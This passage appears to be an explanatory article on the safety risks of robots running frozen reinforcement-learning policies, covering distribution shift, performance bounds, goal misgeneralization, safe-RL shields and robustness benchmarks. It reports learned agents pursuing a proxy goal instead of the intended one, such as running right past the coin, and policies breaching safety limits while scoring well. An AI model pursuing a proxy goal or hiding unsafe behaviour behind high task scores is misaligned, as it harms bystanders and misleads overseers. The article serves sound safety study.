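# Safety risks of robots that run a frozen reinforcement-learning policy in uncontrolled environments

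## What training provides that deployment does not

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a numerical score for the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the machine to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to make robots walk, fly, grasp and carry. A developer trains a policy, here a neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next action, most often in a simulator. The developer usually then freezes the policy by fixing the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before the robot starts work. In an uncontrolled environment, such as a home, street or worksite, the developer neither fixes nor fully knows the objects, people, surfaces and lighting the robot will encounter. Conditions also keep changing after deployment: people move the furniture, rain wets the pavement, and the robot's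 own joints wear. The safety problem is how a frozen policy behaves when conditions differ from those in training.

### A robot that fetches a bowl

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The state is the full condition of the robot and room at one instant, including the exact position of the bowl and of everything on the floor. The robot's policy receives only partial information about the state, called an observation, which consists of one image from a head camera, one from a wrist camera, and readings of the robot's own height, tilt, joint angles and gripper opening. Ten times a second, the policy outputs an action, a list of 15 numbers that set the walking speed, the body height and the targets for the waist, right arm and gripper. A separate, ready-made controller turns the walking commands into leg movements.

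The reward is the number that scores what happens, in this case 1 for a successful fetch and 0 for anything else. An episode is one attempt, from a start state to success, failure or a time limit. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on joining machine learning to control theory, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

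$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from 0, and depends on the state and action at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when $\pi$ chooses the actions. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the robot takes ten actions a second, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it arrives after ten seconds and about 0.13 if it arrives after twenty, so quick success scores higher than slow success. Rayyan and colleagues use no discount and score each attempt as 1 or 0.

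This objective averages reward over the situations that training produces, so a policy can score very well and still behave badly in situations that were rare or absent in training. The reward also covers only what the developer put into it. Schoellig and colleagues note that the common "model-free" methods, which learn a policy without building a model of the robot's physics, do not guarantee safety on their own.

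The bowl-fetching policy first learned to imitate a scripted controller. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate in simulation from 67% to 83%. On the real robot, in rooms not used in training, it succeeded in 73.3% of 30 trials, a considerable result for a policy trained without any real-world data. That result depended on the simulator providing a reward, a reset after every attempt, and a range of conditions that the researchers had chosen, none of which a kitchen will provide.

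### Reward, reset and a chosen range of conditions

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so computing a reward takes a line or two of code. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid to walk between two tables, put one object down and pick another up. One reward term is $\exp(-4(d-0.45)^2)$, where $d$ is the simulated distance between the robot and the object it must grasp. The term peaks at 1 when $d$ is 0.45 and falls on either side. Another term increases with the object's height above the table, up to a cap, and a third penalises force between the finger and the object while the robot sets it down near the tray.

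The policy that Xue and colleagues ran on the real robot receives none of these quantities. They trained a "teacher" policy with access to the full simulated state, then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher's actions using only camera images and joint readings, and deployed only the student. *DreamMimic* (2026), a related humanoid project, uses the same method and describes the contact signals that guide its teacher as "unavailable at deployment".

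A frozen policy can act without a reward, but its performance is no longer reliably measured. If a household robot's success rate falls from 80% to 50% over a winter, there may be no record of it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. In the factory, instruments can test and score every scenario, while in a home feedback is "sporadic at best". Streets and worksites fall somewhere between. A delivery robot can register that it reached the address, but probably not that it forced somebody off the pavement on the way. How much of a reward signal engineers can recover after deployment is a separate question.

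The reset is easier to overlook because it takes so little effort in a simulator. Each time Rayyan and colleagues updated their policy, they ran 32 groups of eight episodes. The episodes in each group began from the same state and differed only in the random noise in the actions. The algorithm compared the eight outcomes, shifted the policy towards the actions that had done better than the group's average, and discarded any group in which all eight attempts had succeeded or all had failed. The researchers call such identical restarts "essentially free in simulation and infeasible in the real world". At the policy's success rate when reinforcement learning began, roughly 80 of the 256 attempts in an update would have failed, with no consequence beyond a score of zero and a fraction of a second of computing for each.

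Resets also determine what a policy gets to learn from. Xue and colleagues began each episode from a snapshot of one of 200 demonstrations that people had steered in the simulator, so some attempts started partway through the task. The teacher succeeded nearly 95% of the time with these snapshots but stalled below 10% without them. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that a reset carries information about the task, because it fixes which states the policy must be able to succeed from. Laboratories that train on physical robots have gone to some trouble to provide resets. Zhu and colleagues list devices used for this, including an auxiliary robot that picks up fallen balls.

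*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the usual assumption that the environment resets between episodes an "oracle reset", and contrasts it with the continual, non-episodic world in which a real robot operates. In a home, a broken bowl stays broken, a robot wedged behind the sofa stays there until somebody pulls it out, and the next task starts from whatever mess the last one left. Some of these states are irreversible, meaning the robot cannot recover from them without outside help. Unless the developer has written a penalty for them, training treats them as no worse than any other way to score zero.

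Of the things training provides, developers have the most control over the range of conditions, and they work hard on it. Their main technique is domain randomization, which means training the policy in many randomly varied simulations so that it tolerates variation. Rayyan and colleagues generated about 150,000 indoor scenes. For each episode, they varied the textures of walls and furniture, the position, colour and strength of the lights, the placement and lens of the cameras, the height of the supporting surface and the position of the bowl. They also added a little noise to every command. Xue and colleagues also varied image blur and camera delay.

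Such a list contains what the developers thought of and could simulate. The one for the bowl-fetching robot has no entry for a person walking past, a wet floor or a bowl full of soup. Rayyan and colleagues point out that their robot cannot brace against a heavy object or recover from a push outside the range of its leg controller. After deployment, conditions depend instead on the householder, the weather and the wear on the machine. The resulting difference between training and deployment conditions is called distribution shift.

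The robot's own body can create a mismatch between training and deployment. On the humanoid that Xue and colleagues used, the camera angle differs from one unit to the next and can drift over time on a single robot. Other changes, such as extra load on the arm or a weakened joint, don't show in the camera image. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated hidden changes like these and tested five frozen policies under eleven of them. The policies, all large pretrained models, completed 27.8% of their tasks on average.

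Some operators can control a robot's surroundings more than others. A warehouse operator can mark lanes, fix the lighting and keep visitors out, which keeps deployment closer to training than a family could at home. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of real-world results, grades the evidence partly by how confined or varied the test conditions were. Its scale runs from simulation only (level 0) through limited and varied laboratory tests (levels 1 and 2) to confined real operation (level 3), varied real operation (level 4) and commercial products (level 5). The survey cautions that these grades are partly subjective, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

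### Frozen weights and a changing response

A policy's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen. Some policies take recent history as input, so the same weights produce different actions after different experiences. The bowl-fetching policy has no memory and acts on a single observation, so earlier events affect its next action only through what the cameras and joint sensors register now.

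In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one walking policy on a large population of randomly generated simulated robots and let its memory persist across several attempts within an episode, even after falls. On a real four-legged robot with one knee locked, a fault absent from training, the policy switched to walking on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it began to step. In some extreme cases, the robot fell at first but did better in later attempts, with no change to the policy's weights. They report that earlier walking policies adjust only over a few hundred milliseconds.

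The memory is still short for a household robot. Liu and colleagues calculate that a six-layer network of their type can draw on at most about 18 seconds of experience, so the policy cannot use yesterday's slip on a rug when the robot crosses the same rug today. Training also fixes how the policy responds to a given history, so its adjustments can be wrong in conditions far enough from those of training.

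Zhang and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and use a separate program to correct its commands. The program compares the robot's actual motion with the motion it should have made. If the arm moved only half as far as commanded, the program infers that the arm is weaker and enlarges the next commands. This raised average success under the eleven hidden changes from 27.8% to 62.9%, without using any reward. The program can restore the motion that the policy planned, but it does not check whether the plan suits the room.

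### How training and then freezing became normal

Developers have frozen reinforcement-learning policies since the field's first well-known successes. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing against itself, and its developer froze it for competition. Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it through AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol; OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2; and the racing program GT Sophy. The practice continued with controllers for physical systems, including high-altitude balloons in 2020 and tokamaks, the ring-shaped magnetic vessels used in fusion research, in 2022. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) cites the balloon controller, built for Google's Loon project, as a good example of industrial deployment.

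Behdin and colleagues give a plausible reason why freezing the policy did so little damage in these cases. The environment was stationary (the rules of Go, for example, don't change) or easy to simulate accurately, or the deployment was too brief or too localized for conditions to drift far. None of this is true for a robot that spends five years in somebody's house.

Trial and error on a physical robot is often slow or unsafe, as Tang and colleagues observe, and training in simulation avoids both problems. Four-legged robots are the clearest success of this approach. Researchers typically trained the early walking policies in simulation and ran them on hardware with no further training. By 2024, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all reported using reinforcement learning in their robots' control systems, for work such as industrial inspection and delivery. Freezing the policy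 was therefore partly a safety measure from the start, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer takes exploratory actions.

### Distribution shift as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) established the weakness of this arrangement as a topic in the safety literature. It defines an accident as a case in which a system built for an intended task produces harmful and unexpected results, and it names distribution shift, a difference between training and deployment conditions, as one of five practical sources of accidents. Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. After training on factory floors, the robot might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it had never encountered a pet.

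"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a system that trains on one distribution of situations, $p_0$, and works in another, $p^*$. The developer has plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. The system should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. The second requirement makes this a safety problem as well as a performance problem. Learned systems tend to fail silently, with high confidence in the wrong answer, and Amodei and colleagues warn that a safety check that relies on a learned model can fail in the same way.

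Harm is distinct from failure at the task. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, completing the task but breaking the vase. A robot that halts a metre short of its destination has failed but will usually have hurt nobody, though stopping can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy.

Most published figures measure only task performance. Xue and colleagues report 54 successes in 59 consecutive real-world trials, which is impressive for a humanoid. But a success rate does not distinguish a missed grasp from a fall onto a bystander, and it counts a completed task as a success no matter what the robot bumped into on the way.

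Researchers and developers have responded to the problem in three main ways. Some train the policy across as wide a range of conditions as is practical, test it thoroughly and then freeze it. Others keep the frozen policy but add a separate safety system that checks each action and overrides dangerous ones. The third approach is to let the robot keep learning while it works, which Behdin and colleagues defend for cases where a trustworthy reward signal is still available after deployment.

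## How a frozen policy fails in conditions it was not trained for

A frozen policy can fail under distribution shift through several distinct mechanisms, and a single accident can involve more than one. People who disagree about how to handle distribution shift mostly agree on what these mechanisms are.

### Unfamiliar input still produces an action

In July 2025, a video that spread online showed a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot about 1.8 metres tall, thrashing violently while it hung from a crane. The whole apparatus then crashed to the ground, narrowly missing nearby technicians. Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK later explained, "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*).

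This is the operator's account. Nobody had independently verified the video when Ngo wrote, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Reinforcement learning may well have produced the policy, since developers do train whole-body policies this way in simulation, but Liv's explanation does not confirm this. *A Unified and General Humanoid Whole-Body Controller for Versatile Locomotion* (2025) describes one such policy that can walk, stand and jump. Another H1 had thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory that May. According to New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*, which discusses a similar clip, one unconfirmed theory is that the tether made the robot's readings resemble a fall and triggered large corrective movements.

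If Liv is right, the robot failed because it kept trying to correct its lean without a floor to push against. In training, a robot that leans can right itself by pressing a foot against the floor. On a crane, the leg swings freely, the torso still leans, and the next observation leads to another correction. *Embrace Collisions* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) notes that earlier humanoid research assumed that only the feet and hands touch the environment. A robot hanging from a crane does not fit that assumption.

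A standard policy network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that outputs a command for any set of sensor readings of the right size. Training shapes the commands for inputs that occurred during training. Nothing in the network weakens its output when an input is unfamiliar, so the command can be as large as the motors allow. For an H1, New Atlas gives a maximum joint torque of 360 newton-metres, which is enough to injure somebody seriously. Weaker commands would not always be safer, because a standing humanoid falls over if its legs go slack.

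*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) showed the same weakness in an early controlled test without any physics. Its test worlds are grids of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, a program must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers trained two standard algorithms of the time on a single layout for a million steps, then moved the bridge by one cell. In the changed world, the algorithms' average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. Some of the trained programs ran into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode.

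The programs received the contents of every cell as input, including the bridge's new position, but they had not learned to connect that position with a sensible action. Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training layout, because training on many variants would have made the test world another familiar case. A developer who uses domain randomization today would routinely vary the bridge's position, but the test still applies to any feature that nobody thought to vary.

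Leike and colleagues also point out that standard reinforcement learning does not account for risk. If the lava never moves in training, a route along its edge earns as much return as one with a wide margin, and more if it is shorter. The policy with the highest return in training can therefore be one that fails after a very small change in the environment.

### Small changes accumulate

A policy can also fail on ordinary inputs if its actions have slightly different effects than they did in training. For example, the floor may be slightly more slippery than in the simulator, or a joint may have gradually worn.

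A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much return a fixed policy can lose in this way. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. For each state and action, compare the distribution of next states in training with the distribution after deployment, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance found anywhere. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and follow the same rule in both places. Then

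$$\left| J_{\text{training}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deployment}}(\pi) \right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up one-step errors along the robot's path. At each step, at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability moves to different next states. Such a move loses at most all the reward from the next step onwards, which is worth $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Summing this loss over all steps, with later steps discounted, introduces another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

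With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The bound allows a loss of 99, so a 1% change in the dynamics could apparently eliminate nearly all the return the policy achieved in training.

The true worst case is about half as bad. Consider a robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright and 0 once it has fallen. In training it never falls. After deployment it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and it can never get up. Its expected return is now

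$$1 + (0.99 \times 0.99) + (0.99 \times 0.99)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 50.3$$

where one 0.99 in each bracket is the discount and the other is the chance of staying upright. The loss is about 49.7.

The two figures differ because the standard bound counts the same probability more than once. It charges for a fresh 1% of lost probability at every step, which comes to 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200. But a robot that has already fallen cannot fall again. Only the robots still upright are at risk, so the share lost after 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and after 200 steps about 87%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected the accounting and derived a bound that no further analysis can improve. With unchanged rewards it is

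$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

They proved that the corrected bound is tight, using a two-state example with the same structure as the falling robot. The two bounds nearly agree for small changes. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the old bound gives a loss of 9.9 and the corrected one gives 9.0. For larger changes, the old bound can exceed the maximum possible loss of 100. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it gives 198, while the corrected bound gives 66.

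Even the corrected figure is a serious problem for a robot. A robot that takes ten actions a second, with a 1% chance of falling at each step, has a 37% chance of still being upright after ten seconds and about a 0.2% chance after a minute. The loss is greater for longer tasks. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.999, which gives weight to rewards over roughly 100 seconds instead of ten, the same 1% chance reduces the return by 91%.

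The result also depends heavily on the fall being permanent. If the fallen robot had a 10% chance per step of getting up, the loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ would drop from about 50 to about 8. A simulator that resets after every fall is therefore a poor guide to the consequences of a fall on a worksite.

The bound has a weakness as a description of real machines because total variation distance measures how much probability has moved but not how far. In a simulator without randomness, a slight change in friction that shifts every next state by a millimetre gives $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest possible value, even though a robot might cope with the change easily. Developers therefore cannot use the formula to work out how much wear is safe. It does show that small errors at each step do not guarantee a small error over a whole task.

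### The policy cannot tell which environment it is in

A problem is partially observed when the policy's current input leaves out something that the best action depends on, for example when a camera cannot see behind a door. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) identifies limited training data as another cause. A limited set of training situations is consistent with many different rules about the world. In a new situation, the policy's input does not reveal which of these rules is true, so the problem becomes partially observed even if the sensors capture everything.

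The paper's main example is a guessing game with pictures of clothing. In each episode, the program receives one picture and must name the item. A correct guess scores 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess scores −1, and the program must guess again with the same picture. In training, the best policy is to give the right name every time, and a network with enough capacity can learn to do this for every training picture.

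For illustration, suppose the policy is shown a picture that was not in the training set. The training data support "shirt" with probability 0.6, "coat" with 0.3 and "dress" with 0.1, and the episode stops after 20 guesses. Because the trained policy is deterministic and has no memory, it gives the same answer each time it receives the picture. If "shirt" is wrong, it answers "shirt" for all 20 guesses. At a loss of one point per wrong guess, its expected score is $-0.4 \times 20 = -8$.

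A policy that remembers its guesses can work by elimination, trying "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". Its expected score is $-(0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2) = -0.5$. Without memory, the best policy guesses at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or about 47%, 33% and 19%, and scores about −1.7. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, a standard algorithm learned to repeat its wrong guesses. It performed as well in training as two variants, but did worse on new pictures than both the variant that switched to random guessing after an error and the one that used elimination.

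Ghosh and colleagues call the underlying problem an "epistemic POMDP". POMDP stands for partially observed Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information, and "epistemic" means that the missing information is knowledge about the world. Let $D$ be the training data and $P(M \mid D)$ the probability that the true environment is $M$, given those data. At the start of each episode, chance selects one environment $M$ from this distribution and keeps it fixed. The policy's input shows the state within $M$ but never the identity of $M$. The expected return in a new situation is then

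$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[\, J_M(\pi) \,\big]$$

provided that the probabilities assigned before training were sound. In general, the policy that maximizes this quantity needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about $M$. If memory is ruled out, the best policy is generally random to some degree.

When a robot is unsure which environment it is in, its best action can be one that would be wrong in every environment the developer considers possible. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. In a new zoo with an unfamiliar map, looking through the windows is better unless the robot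 reads more than 95% of new maps correctly. Ordinary training does not reward the policy for gathering information that it doesn't need in the training environments.

This applies to policies without memory, like the bowl-fetching humanoid's. If the gripper slips off a bowl and the arm returns to where it was, the policy will receive nearly the same observation and repeat nearly the same reach. It also helps explain why the walking policy with a long memory did better after its first falls.

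Failures do less harm and are easier to detect in the guessing game than in a kitchen. A wrong guess loses one point and changes nothing else, while a wrong grasp may smash the bowl. A wrong guess is also always detectable, because the episode continues. Eliminating options by trial is therefore safe only where failed attempts do little harm and can be recognised. Random actions are a poor substitute for memory in a robot with strong arms. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding a standard amount of randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the situation is.

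They also tested the idea on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, with 200 levels for training. Their method trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels and penalises disagreement with a combined policy. It beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of the games and equalled it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from, a decline that a developer watching only the training score would have missed.

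### The policy learned a cue that coincided with the goal

A frozen policy can also fail while still moving skilfully. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random positions, the character still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

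The reward was correct throughout, since the developers wanted the policy to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. But reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The policy keeps its skills in the new conditions but scores badly because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible.

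It is unclear what it means for a network to have a goal, so the researchers offer a formal test. For a given path $\tau$ through the environment, let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be its average probability over policies that pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its average probability over policies in general, whether or not they pursue a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the return is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average, which means the behaviour is better explained by assuming the policy pursues a wrong goal than by assuming no goal. The researchers calculated these quantities only in a small grid world. In the video games, they inferred the goal from behaviour and ran further experiments to distinguish "move right" from rival explanations such as "move to the wall".

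A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained program mostly ran into the coin on its way to the right, and it may have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

Small changes to the training levels sometimes helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the problem shrank greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the policy to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game with cheese in the upper right corner, the policy kept using location as a cue until the region containing the cheese was quite large. The training levels in these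 games already varied a great deal in layout, but this did not help because the target's location, the one thing that could separate the cue from the goal, stayed fixed.

This kind of failure can also occur without a fixed target position. Langosco and colleagues trained another policy to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training, and the reward had not distinguished between them.

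These results come from video games, and no comparable experiment on a physical robot supports them. But the conditions that produce this kind of failure are common enough. Suppose a developer trains a robot to clear away finished drinks, and every cup in the simulator is empty. A policy that removes all cups then earns the same reward as one that removes only empty cups. In a home, the robot may take a full cup of hot tea off the table with a steady grip and without pausing.

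Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a capable system can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. The comparison is less clear for a 47-kilogram humanoid, because an accident may also do serious harm. Competent failures are troublesome in a home or workplace because smooth, purposeful movement gives a bystander no reason to reach for the stop button.

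### Safety constraints on unseen patients

A natural response to all this is to put safety into the training objective. In "safe reinforcement learning", the developer defines a cost $C$ for dangerous events, alongside the reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

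The constraint limits expected cost averaged over the training conditions. Cost accumulates over time just as return does, so the effects of small changes in the dynamics can add up and push a policy over its limit, as they did when the robot fell.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such constraints hold when conditions change, using simulated diabetes treatment. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, and the policy cannot observe this difference, much as a robot cannot see a weakened joint through its camera.

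The researchers trained eight safe-learning algorithms, with a separate policy for each of three age groups and three forms of diabetes and treatment. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested the policies, without further training, on nine other patients for each form of diabetes. The tests covered seven simulated days instead of the one day used in training.

One algorithm performed poorly everywhere. The other seven kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time for the training patient, but only 74% to 78% of the time for unseen patients. That drop of 8 to 13 percentage points means roughly two to three more hours a day outside the healthy range. Kwon and colleagues give more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index as examples of the safety requirements that training was meant to satisfy. The average results of all seven algorithms met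 both requirements for the training patient but neither for the unseen patients.

Training on one patient is a deliberately extreme case, meant to represent scarce data. The experiment shows that a constraint satisfied in narrow training may not hold in new conditions, but it does not show how much of the gap would remain after training on hundreds of varied patients.

Kwon and colleagues then left the policies frozen and added a safety filter called a shield. It predicts the patient's glucose for each of the policy's most likely recommendations, using a learned model that adapts to the patient's recent history. If the predicted glucose is outside a safe range, the shield makes that recommendation less likely. When glucose is below 60 milligrams per decilitre, the shield stops predicting, blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the shield raised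 time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. For type 1 patients, results ranged from no improvement to a gain of 8 points.

The gains were less consistent for type 2 patients without a pump. Time in range rose for all eight algorithms, though by less than a percentage point for two of them, and glucose swung more widely with three. The shield also did little for the worst policies, because it can only reweight what the policy proposes. A simpler shield with fixed rules often left patients worse off than no shield. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which pushed glucose too low, and the low glucose then triggered extra food. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

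### Which changes do the most damage

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement on robot tasks in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark. They trained each policy by its usual method, froze it and tested it under controlled disturbances from six sources. They used five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition.

| Source of shift | What changes | Examples |
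|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the world responds to an action | Friction, gravity, body shape, wind, pushes |
| Observation | What reaches the policy from the sensors | Noise, bias, missing readings |
| Action | What the motors do with a command | Calibration error, limited force |
| Reward or cost | The score | Noisy or biased feedback |
| Latency | Timing | Late sensor readings, late actions, uneven control rate |
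| Semantics | The scene or the task | Lighting, blur, distracting objects, a moved goal |

A shift in reward matters only to a robot that is still learning. The other five can all affect a frozen policy.

The main comparison covered 20 algorithms and 220 disturbance settings on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Six algorithms were standard and 14 were "robust", meaning they had a built-in defence, such as domain randomization or an adversary that disturbs the policy's input during training. Chen and colleagues sorted the disturbances into four levels of severity. Both groups performed worse as the disturbances grew. On a common scale, where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust algorithms led the standard ones at every level, by 10.3 points at the mildest and by 5.1, their smallest lead, at the most severe.

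Some defences also worked best against disturbances they were not designed for. Domain randomization, designed for changes in dynamics, gave the best results against both those changes and delayed actions. A method designed to resist disturbed observations also did best against disturbed actions. Chen and colleagues caution that these rankings depend on the task and the particular disturbance, so a developer cannot choose a method by its label alone.

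Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks that the researchers examined for combined shifts. Delays were the second most harmful for a simulated hopping robot, which lost about two-thirds of its score because a late correction during a hop makes it fall. For a simulated arm that pushes objects, the second most harmful change was a moved goal, which lowered its score by about a quarter. When several shifts happened at once, as they usually do in a real building, the strongest algorithms fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

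The researchers also tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model (a large model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions), after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of putting a battery into a computer mouse. In a simulator, it kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the heaviest image blur. This comparison depends on how large the experimenters made each change, but size alone does not explain the difference, because changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did and barely reduced performance. Someone judging by eye which conditions are close to training could easily rank them in the wrong order.

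In two further simulated tests by Chen and colleagues, some policies that scored well on their task were still unsafe. On a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid than the H1, the two policies with the highest walking scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of trials when their actions were delayed. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomization matched the 99.6% score of the best method, which penalises uncertain safety outcomes during training. But the domain-randomized policy exceeded the safety limit on joint strain in every episode, while the best method stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

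## The case for training widely, testing and then freezing

If friction, delay and blur can make a policy fail, a developer can include more of them in training, test the policy thoroughly and then freeze it. Developers already release most robots trained by reinforcement learning this way.

### The tested policy is the one that runs

Freezing lets engineers test the exact network that will control the robot in a customer's house. If the policy kept updating itself, they would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each update. Behdin and colleagues, who argue for continual learning, describe this problem at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a system that updates itself as it matches drivers with riders. Its developers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before releasing it everywhere. Mistakes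 by a humanoid can be more serious, since a bad step can injure someone, whereas a bad match only makes someone wait longer for a car.

Freezing also lets evidence accumulate. If 500 robots run the same weights, an hour of walking by one is evidence about the other 499. When one falls, engineers can feed its recorded sensor readings to an identical copy of the network, find the commands that led to the fall, and test a repair before sending it to the whole fleet. The robots won't move identically, because their cameras and joints differ, but the same inputs produce the same commands once the developer switches off the random noise used in training. The robots also share weaknesses, so a staircase that trips one will probably trip the rest.

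And because a frozen policy no longer explores, the people around the robot are not part of an experiment.

Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed policy is enough for some problems, such as checkers, where a program has provably solved the game and further learning could not improve its win rate. A defender of freezing can argue that walking is more like checkers than it seems. Gravity is constant, legs obey the same mechanics everywhere, and much of the difference between pavements is in a few quantities such as friction, slope and step height. A policy that works across the plausible range of those quantities has little left to learn. The argument is weaker for housework, where the variety is in objects and people. Even for walking, the argument depends on tests, because the usual training methods do not guarantee safety.

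### How domain randomization works

Domain randomization turns the idea of a plausible range into a training procedure. Let $\xi$ be a list of numbers that describes one simulated world: its friction, the robot's mass, the delay in its motors and so on. The developer chooses a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over such worlds, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return averaged over all of them:

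$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\, J_{\xi}(\pi) \,\big]$$

In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps of this method to train a humanoid that crosses stairs, gaps and slopes using a depth camera at its waist.

1. **Choose the parameters.** The researchers listed quantities that could differ between simulator and reality, including the mass of the body and limbs, motor strength, ground friction, the delay before a command takes effect, and the position and angle of the camera.
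2. **Choose a range for each.** They let motor strength, for example, vary between 80% and 120% of its normal value.
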